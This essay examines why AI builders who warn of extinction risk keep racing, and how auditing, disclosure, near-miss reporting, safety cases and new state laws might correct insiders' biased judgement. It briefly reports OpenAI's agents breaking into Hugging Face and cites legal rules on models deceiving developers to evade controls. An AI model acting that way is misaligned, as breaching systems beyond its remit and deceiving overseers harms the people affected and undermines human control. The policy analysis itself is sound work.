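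There could still be a weaker tendency, but there are too few companies to detect one. Suppose someone ranks the leaders of the five American frontier companies by how strongly they have warned about AI, and puts them in the order Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg. Without xAI, the other four companies' grades follow that order exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. With xAI included, the rank correlation drops from 1 to

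$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 12}{5\times 24} = 0.4$$

where $d$ is the difference between a company's place in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of companies. Random rankings of five companies would produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. One company therefore decides the answer, and so can the person who does the ranking, because there is no obvious reason to put Altman above Hassabis. Detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5 reliably would take about 30 companies. Even if that many existed, they would not be independent, because they hire one another's staff, copy one another's policies and face many of the same laws.

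The grades leave out the breach, OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The institute also treats leaders' public warnings as relevant evidence about a company, so warning people may raise its grade a little. That would make stated risk and good conduct seem more closely connected than they are. The institute has also campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, which may influence what it chooses to measure. Correcting for these problems would not raise xAI's grade much, since the company did badly in all six areas graded and has fallen from a D since the previous edition.

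Musk's case has several possible explanations. xAI is younger than its main American rivals and may not have built up the staff and documents that earn good marks. Musk may have warned about AI partly to criticise competitors, or may sincerely expect danger and think that a fast-moving xAI reduces it. Musk's support for SB 1047 suggests that the warnings were not only talk. Still, someone who knew only Musk's estimate would have guessed wrongly about how xAI behaves.

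Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its founding date, country and founders stay the same. Anthropic's leaders warned at least as loudly in June 2026 as in 2023, but the company dropped its pledge to pause in between. OpenAI became more cautious after July 2026, when its own agents had just broken into another company. In these two cases, a concrete failure seems to have affected conduct more than a high stated estimate of risk did.

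No company does well on the danger its leaders describe as the worst. The Index grades companies separately on existential safety, which covers how prepared they are to control AI much more capable than today's. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best marks, a D+ each, and six of the nine companies failed. The panel judged the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

### A comparison with nuclear reactors

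A stated risk of 10% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Take the warning from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, reported by Axios, of a more than 10% risk of extinction within ten years. If the yearly risk $a$ is the same throughout the decade, a total of 10% means

$$1-(1-a)^{10} = 0.10, \qquad a \approx 1.05\%$$

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break up, at or below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. Hubinger's figure is about 100 times higher, so a regulator who applied the same goal to AI would find the risk too high even if Hubinger had overestimated it tenfold.

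But the two numbers come from different methods. Nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor could fail and combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of them measured over decades of operation. Nobody has a comparable record of how often superhuman AI systems escape control. Hubinger's estimate is a judgement, and an equally well-informed colleague might give 1% or 50%. Engineers' calculations can also be badly wrong, as NASA's figures for the shuttle were, but other people can check them line by line.

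The reactor figure is also a limit on what the regulator will accept, while Hubinger's is a prediction. The AI risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over ten years. If most of it comes from systems that companies haven't built yet, the risk could be well below 1% this year and well above it in a later year.

The comparison is also uneven because Hubinger's estimate covers the whole AI industry, while the nuclear goal covers one reactor. The United States has a little under 100 power reactors. If each only just met the goal, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be nearly 1% a year, about the same as Hubinger's figure for AI, and the hundredfold gap would disappear.

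The remaining difference is the amount of harm. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material and nobody died in the accident. Americans have accepted a risk of roughly 1% a year of another event like that, while Hubinger gave similar odds that everyone dies.

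## Why people who expect a serious risk keep building AI

Hubinger, who gives those odds, leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology. After Jacob Coxon's resignation made such estimates widely known, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described lawmakers, investors and ordinary people asking why anyone would race toward something "its own builders believe could destroy us". This question did not arise about Thomas Midgley, because he said leaded gasoline was safe.

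At least six explanations fit a person who warns about AI and keeps building it. They differ in what should change that person's behaviour:

| Explanation | What should change the builder's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The benefits outweigh the risk | Evidence that waiting would reduce the risk by more than it costs in lost benefits |
| No single company can stop the race | A credible agreement with rivals, or a law that binds them all |
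| A careful developer is better than a careless one | A more careful rival taking the lead |
| The gain is private and the loss is shared | Lower pay, fewer shares or personal liability |
| People hold the estimate without acting on it | A vivid event, more than a higher estimate |
| Alarm is marketing | The warnings should stop when they no longer pay |

### What a year's delay would cost

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. 龙, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, reports that when CBS asked Amodei about a bill to ban superintelligence, he said he couldn't accept losing the medical breakthroughs.

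A person can reasonably accept some danger for benefits this large, as patients do when they agree to surgery. But the benefits are a better argument for building AI eventually than for building it quickly. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Even if AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to about that many deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

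Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, that reduction should be worth far more than 0.75 points, even though some catastrophes would leave many survivors.

Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, but writes that this made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. That may be right, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was then a young company trying to catch up with its competitors. By September 2026 Anthropic had a strong position, and Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would not require developers to sacrifice their "commercial advantage". The evidence and the company's interests changed in the same direction,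 so the timing of his change of mind can't show which one mattered.

### Whether one company can slow down

Anthropic argues that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* likewise described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

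*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) sets out a theory of how competition can make AI companies less careful. Customers, courts and regulators give companies in most industries reasons to make safe products, but these reasons appear to be weaker in AI, and competition weakens them further by rewarding speed. If the companies would all prefer to be more careful than competition allows, they face a collective action problem, in which each does what makes sense for itself and all end up worse off.

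In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". If it is inevitable, a company achieves little by staying out. But he also criticises the belief that doom is inevitable as self-fulfilling. Belief in an inevitable race can be self-fulfilling too, because each company that acts on it gives the others another reason to hurry.

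Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, wants developers to pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he argues that researchers probably won't settle the basic disputes about AI's dangers until it is too late to change course. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he answers the claim that a company can't usefully stop by itself. One company could announce that it had halted its most advanced training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the others didn't follow. Irving writes that a company can define such a pause to suit its own teams, which is "much easier" than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

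On this view, companies overstate the coordination problem when they treat a permanent solo halt as the only alternative to racing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company sees a 10% chance that its rivals would join a temporary pause, and thinks a joint pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The chance that rivals join then reduces the risk by 0.5 points on average. If they don't join, the company loses some of its lead, and less careful developers gain influence. Attempting the pause still reduces the risk overall unless a failed attempt would add more than about 0.56 points. A company that says a solo pause would backfire needs its own estimate of each of these numbers.

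Irving concedes that a company making a conditional pause would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were responding, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, is more openly sceptical of the industry's excuse. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all warn about AI while taking part in the race, and asks what would stop them if they agreed on a mutual pause. She doubts that such capable people are "bringing their A game" to the problem. Her post mostly asks questions, and Amodei's statements answer some of them. He says that certain agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support, and that it would be hard to check whether authoritarian governments comply. These are real obstacles to a worldwide pause, but a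 company could still try Irving's version.

Companies also tend to assume that winning the race to build highly capable AI would bring enormous benefits. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and argues that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability. If that is right, countries and companies have less reason to race, even when their rivals won't stop.

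Builders who sincerely wanted to escape a race should support rules that bind everyone, but the record of AI companies is mixed. OpenAI has lobbied against some compulsory audits. Amodei has asked governments to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and has committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for the others. The rest of his plan, including limits on the speed of progress, depends on other companies or governments.

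### The argument for being the careful one

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still make money, and rivals then compete with it on safety. He adds that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers.

The writer Scott Alexander has defended a version of this argument against people who want safety-minded companies to stop unilaterally and their employees to quit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's view that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Alexander therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on careful companies staying ahead and spending their lead on safety, which they can't do if all their careful people have left. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reason for the world to prepare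 for a race, but not as proof that a particular person or company should join one.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as a nationalist's plan for America to dominate AI. Both believe that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore speed up. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that he would much prefer a mutual pause by everyone, or failing that by the most safety-minded companies. This is a real difference, since the nationalist doesn't want a pause at all. But Buterin is right that any developer can use the argument, and if five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong.

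### An error of two points

Suppose a builder puts the chance of a catastrophe at 11% if their company stays out of AI development and 10% if it takes part. If they want to reduce the risk, they should take part.

Suppose a builder believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 11% if their company stays out and 10% if it takes part, but the true figures are the other way round. The company raises the risk by one point, while the builder believes the company lowers it by one. Each of the builder's figures is off by only one point, but the builder is wrong by two points about the company's effect. Anyone who asked for the builder's p(doom) would hear 10%, and might well think the builder frank for saying so.

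A slight bias would be enough to produce an error this small. In the debating tournaments, randomly assigning debaters to a side shifted the odds they gave to a convenient fact by about 13%. Moving a risk estimate between 10% and 11%, in either direction, shifts its odds by about 10 to 11%. The comparison is rough because the debaters were judging ordinary facts, but they had held their side for only 15 minutes.

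To estimate their company's influence, builders have to answer questions that nobody can settle with data: whether someone else would have built the same model a few months later, whether the company's progress makes its rivals hurry, whether they copy its safeguards as well as its products, and whether its leaders will really stop when the danger becomes acute. Pay, status and loyalty all bias builders toward favourable answers, which let them keep a salary and an interesting job and avoid concluding that their friends and colleagues are making a disaster more likely.

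People can engage in this kind of motivated reasoning while sincerely believing in the danger. A high estimate of the risk may even make it easier, because the careful company's work seems more important when the outlook without it is worse. If five companies each raised the risk by one percentage point while believing they lowered it by one, they would together add five points, even though everyone involved was sincerely trying to prevent a catastrophe.

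Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by asking staff at every frontier company how much their own employer and each of its rivals raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. If people generally said that their own company lowered the risk and the others raised it, then either the staff of each company or the staff of its rivals would be wrong about that company. Surveys that ask only for the chance of catastrophe can't detect this pattern.

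### Private gain and estimates that change nothing

Some builders could understand their company's influence well and still carry on. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Grace imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet, which they think has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. They care a lot about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their career. Calling off the project would badly damage their career to avoid a 1% risk to that future. If calling it off would end their career, they would do so only if they valued humanity's future more than 100 times as much as their career. At a 10% risk, the threshold would be ten times.

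Grace notes that the temptation is stronger when the harm is decades away, since the builder enjoys the benefits first. That doesn't apply to Hubinger, who is worried about the next ten years. But even when the danger is soon, each employee adds very little to it. If a company with 5,000 staff raises the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and each employee is equally responsible, each adds 1 in 500,000 to their own chance of dying. Many people would accept that for a good salary. Across 8 billion people, the same added risk amounts to 16,000 expected deaths.

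*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that some worried researchers also stay because they feel that leaving would change nothing, and because of money, reputation and visas. In the United States, researchers on the common H-1B visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job. If these are the main reasons people stay, a collective pledge or an easier visa should lead some of them to leave without changing their estimate of the risk.

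Other people may keep their estimate of the risk separate from their working life, as some nuclear workers at La Hague seem to have done. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed AI researchers off the record, and some think there is a chance that their technology will kill everyone. Qureshi, introducing a conversation with Sun, says "they're building it anyway." Interviews like these show that some people expect a serious risk and keep building, but not how common this is.

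The people who warn about AI may also be partly different from those who build it. A commenter quoted in *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* believes that most staff at the frontier companies don't take their leaders' talk of extinction seriously, though this is one person's impression, with no data behind it. If the commenter is right, many employees think the danger is small, and only their worried leaders and colleagues have a contradiction to explain.

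### How much an insider's word should count

An outsider has to decide how far to believe an insider who might have any of these motives. Suppose the outsider starts with a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous. Insiders call it safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it is dangerous. If an insider calls it safe, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.9}=\frac{0.12}{0.84}\approx14\%$$

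If an insider calls the technology dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 20% to 50%, because insiders give this warning about 40% of dangerous technologies and only 10% of safe ones. An insider's warning is therefore much more informative than an insider's reassurance.

That changes if alarm also pays. Suppose insiders now call the technology dangerous 30% of the time when it is safe, and still 40% of the time when it isn't. A warning then raises the outsider's estimate only to 25%. Alternatively, reassurance might pay so well that insiders seldom warn anyone, even when they should:

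| Incentive | Says "dangerous" when it is safe | Says "dangerous" when it is dangerous | Estimate after "safe" | Estimate after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 40% | 14% | 50% |
| Alarm also pays | 30% | 40% | 18% | 25% |
| Reassurance pays more | 2% | 15% | 18% | 65% |

A warning from an insider who gains by raising alarm is still weak evidence of danger. About five such warnings, if independent, would be as strong as one from the insiders in the original example. But warnings from people who read each other's posts and work in the same building are not independent, so five of them may be little stronger than one.

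### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, that some people and companies benefit from fear of AI. He says large developers have used it to push for rules that burden their competitors, especially those who release their models openly. In his view, fear also interests investors, attracts attention, lets people present themselves as saviours, and helps anyone who sells advice on complying with new laws.

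Ng also describes a subtler process, in which someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives praise or attention, and says something stronger next time. Eventually they feel obliged to be consistent with their earlier statements. They could end up sincerely believing an exaggerated estimate, much as the debaters came to believe their own arguments.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that the leaders issued their warnings before they had companies to promote. This is true of Altman, Musk and Amodei. In 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei was discussing whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI and worrying in public about an arms race. Alexander also cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction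 or a similar disaster, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the danger to sell shares. It is much weaker evidence against Ng's account of gradual commitment, because someone who first warned about AI in 2013 has had a long time to become attached to the warning. The survey is better evidence, since most of those researchers had no frontier company to promote, although non-response may be a problem here too.

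Alexander goes further and says that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or people who have quit. Nobody can establish that without a representative survey of frontier company staff. His examples of people unaffiliated with a major AI company also include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the risk at 10% to 50%, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

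The opposite charge, that reassurance serves companies, has support from within the industry. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Calm statements make it easier to sell products and resist regulation. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The tobacco debate is a precedent. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes how people arguing before Congress in the 1960s used the work of Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, to cast doubt on the link between cigarettes and lung cancer.

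People who criticise alarm about AI have interests too. Ng describes himself as strongly in favour of open-source AI, which strict safety rules could restrict. He says that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) similarly urges people to take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American companies.

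Each charge is plausible, but for different speakers. A chief executive who is courting investors and asking for rules that rivals would struggle to meet is closest to the table row in which the speaker benefits from alarm. An employee whose shares would lose value if the public became afraid is closest to the last row. An academic may be closer to the original example, though academics also enjoy attention.

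Many statements combine alarm and reassurance, as when an executive says that AI is extremely dangerous and that their own company is unusually careful. Ng's saviour motive and the two-point error both favour this combination. Outsiders should therefore be most sceptical when a builder claims that their company's participation makes everyone safer. They can take the builder's general warning more seriously, especially when people with nothing to sell agree.

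Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, so the public may discount what both groups say.

### Equity, departures and changes of view

There is little direct evidence on how working at an AI company changes a person's view of the risk, and most of it consists of individual cases.

Some people have risked a lot of money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alexander writes that Coxon probably gave up millions too. These sacrifices count against the claim that all alarm is marketing, but they don't show how shares affect the judgement of people who keep them.

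Former employees who say nothing may still be worried. In a statement quoted in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic says it used to include non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, before deciding that this conflicted with its mission. It adds that nobody ever risked losing vested shares for criticising the company. Researchers who counted only public critics would still miss anyone who had signed such terms and kept quiet.

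Altman's public statements became more optimistic between his 2015 warning and late 2023, when he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. The change could reflect self-deception, a wish to reassure regulators, or a sincere response to how well the new models behaved. By September 2026 he was supporting a slowdown.

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later gave even odds of doom soon after AI reached human level. In November 2026, Patel reported in *Paul Christiano* that he had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, still gave a 1 in 3 chance that within a year, without any slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government. He also wanted companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Joining the board had not made him publicly optimistic, but the two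 estimates are for different events, so they don't show whether his view of the risk had changed.

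## What has corrected insiders' judgement of risk

Paul Christiano kept warning about AI in public after he joined OpenAI's board, but a company's safety can't depend on it appointing directors who do that. Other industries have tried to correct insiders' judgement by changing who checks their work and who pays for the checks. The best test of this approach took place at factories in Gujarat, in western India.

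### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper, since the regulator certified auditors, could strike off any who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running.

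Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile factory cost around 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

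Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers without measuring anything.

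Across all pollutants, the results were roughly these:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, about 66% of reports that a plant met a limit were true under the old rules, compared with 92% under the new ones.

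Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms. Because these firms could measure pollution properly when they had a reason to, the result also suggests that most of the false reports were deliberate or careless. The trial is therefore strong evidence about strategic misreporting but weaker evidence about self-deception. Still, an auditor whom the plant neither chose nor pays has less reason to take its side, and taking a side was enough to bias the agents in Moore and colleagues' study even when they were paid a flat fee.

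About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement came from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The average also depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports led plants to clean up when their pollution was high enough to make these penalties likely.

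Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all auditors under the new rules became eligible for it at once. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work alone. Auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checked their work, and those known for leniency would still win business unless auditors were assigned at random. The benefits could also fade after two years if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

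### Disclosure, warnings and bonuses

Making people declare their interests is much easier, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is meant to make listeners give less weight to what a conflicted adviser tells them.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that listeners don't discount advice enough when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, and that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing one. An adviser who expects the client to mark down a valuation has a reason to raise it first. Advisers may also feel they have given fair warning, which makes exaggeration seem more acceptable.

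Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser thinks an asset is worth $100 but gains if the client overvalues it. Without disclosing this conflict of interest, the adviser says $120 and the client believes it. After disclosing it, the adviser says $150 and the client takes off $20. The client then values the asset at $130, which is further from the truth than $120.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studied both of the advisers' motives in further experiments. Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker argue that it works best in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obviously lying. This matters for engineers and scientists because their bias is often sincere. Ron Fouchier disclosed his patent and his funding, but readers couldn't tell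 from these how far to adjust his estimate of the risk from altered bird flu. His critics could adjust it only because he had also published each step of the calculation.

Warning people about their own bias has little effect either. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a version of the mock lawsuit in which people read about the bias before predicting the judge's award. They expected their opponents to be biased but didn't correct their own predictions. By then they had already read the case from one side. Having people write down the weaknesses in their own case helped more, which gave them something new to weigh.

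Bonuses for accuracy help mainly when people have something to measure, such as the dots in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. Auditors in Gujarat could earn their bonuses by taking a sample, but an AI researcher estimating the chance of extinction has nothing comparable to measure.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and close calls confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it for the aviation regulator since 1976 and removes names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintended violation if the person reports it within ten days, which removes much of the usual reason for keeping quiet. A review published by LSE of Macrae's book on airline safety also credits investigators' rules of thumb for interpreting small deviations.

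American airlines have become extremely safe, but it is hard to tell how much confidential reporting contributed. Aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and no controlled trial compared airlines with and without confidential reporting.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined which events airlines learn from. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines made safety changes after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of major danger. Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those that look harmless "might be slipping through the cracks."

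Confidential reporting therefore seems to do more to get people to speak up about problems than to stop organizations from treating those problems as normal. An airline can receive an honest report and still treat the event as proof that its defences work, just as people in the Mars rover experiments relaxed after near misses. A regulator could counter this by fully investigating a random sample of the reports that look harmless.

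### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, Britain brought in rules in 1992. The operator of an offshore installation must now write a safety case, a documented argument that it has identified what could cause a major accident and has controlled the risks. The installation can't operate until the regulator accepts the safety case.

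Requiring the operator to justify the whole installation puts the burden of proof on the operator, as critics of the Challenger launch wanted. It can also slow the normalization of departures from the design, because the operator has to justify even those that staff have stopped noticing.

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Britain applied the rules to the whole industry, so there is no good comparison group, and it moved offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, which makes the effect of the rules hard to isolate. Insiders also write most of each safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed the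 aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. NASA had made the same mistake when it took 24 shuttle landings as evidence that the shuttle was safe.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns, pays and checks auditors | Incentives, and companies' choice of lenient auditors | Errors in judgements that nobody can measure again |
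| Disclosure of interests | Listeners' ignorance of the incentive | The insider's bias, which may grow |
| Writing down the weaknesses of one's own case | A one-sided search for reasons | The stake in the answer |
| Confidential reporting | Silence | False comfort from harmless-looking near misses |
| Safety cases | Normalization | Insiders' control over the argument |
| Whistleblower protection | Silence, and selection through firing doubters | Selection through who applies for the job |

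Selection is the hardest of these causes to correct from inside a company, because no remedy in the table leads worried people to apply for jobs at OceanGate or a chemical company. Outside reviewers can supply the missing opinions, provided the company doesn't choose reviewers who already agree with it.

### The new state laws on AI

Three American states have passed laws that apply some of these remedies to AI developers. The strictest duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

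| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Company must publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
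| State must accept the safety argument before a release | No | No | No |

A safety framework resembles a safety case, but a company can train or release a model without any of these states accepting its framework. The company also sets its own limits. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires a company that significantly changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes a weakened pledge easier to spot, but doesn't stop a company from weakening it. An auditor who checks a company against its latest framework could also miss years of gradual loosening, unless someone compares that framework with the first.

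The three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. They therefore address lying more than self-deception. An executive who understates the risk in good faith would break the law only if the statement was unreasonable.

Incident reporting covers few near misses. An event counts as an incident if someone dies or is injured after a company loses control of a model or an outsider gains access to the model's inner workings. It also counts if a model causes a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, an event counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents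 injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar breach would probably count only under the deception rule, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did.

The Californian and Illinois laws protect some employees who raise concerns. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the Californian rules overall but credits them with secure reporting channels and notices that tell staff their rights. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, though an officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. These requirements could get bad news past managers who might otherwise filter it out. But the Act covers only employees responsible for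 assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so a researcher in another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Who chooses and pays the AI auditor

Amendments in the California Assembly would have required audits from 2030, to give AI auditing firms time to grow, and New York's original bill also required audits. Neither final law includes the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

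Illinois kept the requirement, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules would stop a company from openly buying a favourable report, but it could still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

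Gujarat's old rules were stricter in some respects. The regulator there certified auditors and limited how long they could work for the same plant. The Illinois Act does neither, and it doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

Illinois does have some advantages over Gujarat. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. An audit firm that approved a company shortly before a public disaster could lose much of its other business. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a market with few firms, but they warn that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

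The audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so even an honest audit could pass a company with weak standards. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue that makes a company subject to the audits. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were mainly those that faced closure or disconnection.

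Illinois could copy the central pool. Its law already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a similar charge. A state agency could collect audit fees in the same way, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. Each assignment might have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated financial audits, because an auditor needs time to learn how an AI company works. The second team could check whether a safeguard blocks the requests that the first auditor reported, but it couldn't measure the chance that a future model escapes control.

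The first audits are more than a year away, and the rules could change for political reasons before then. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.
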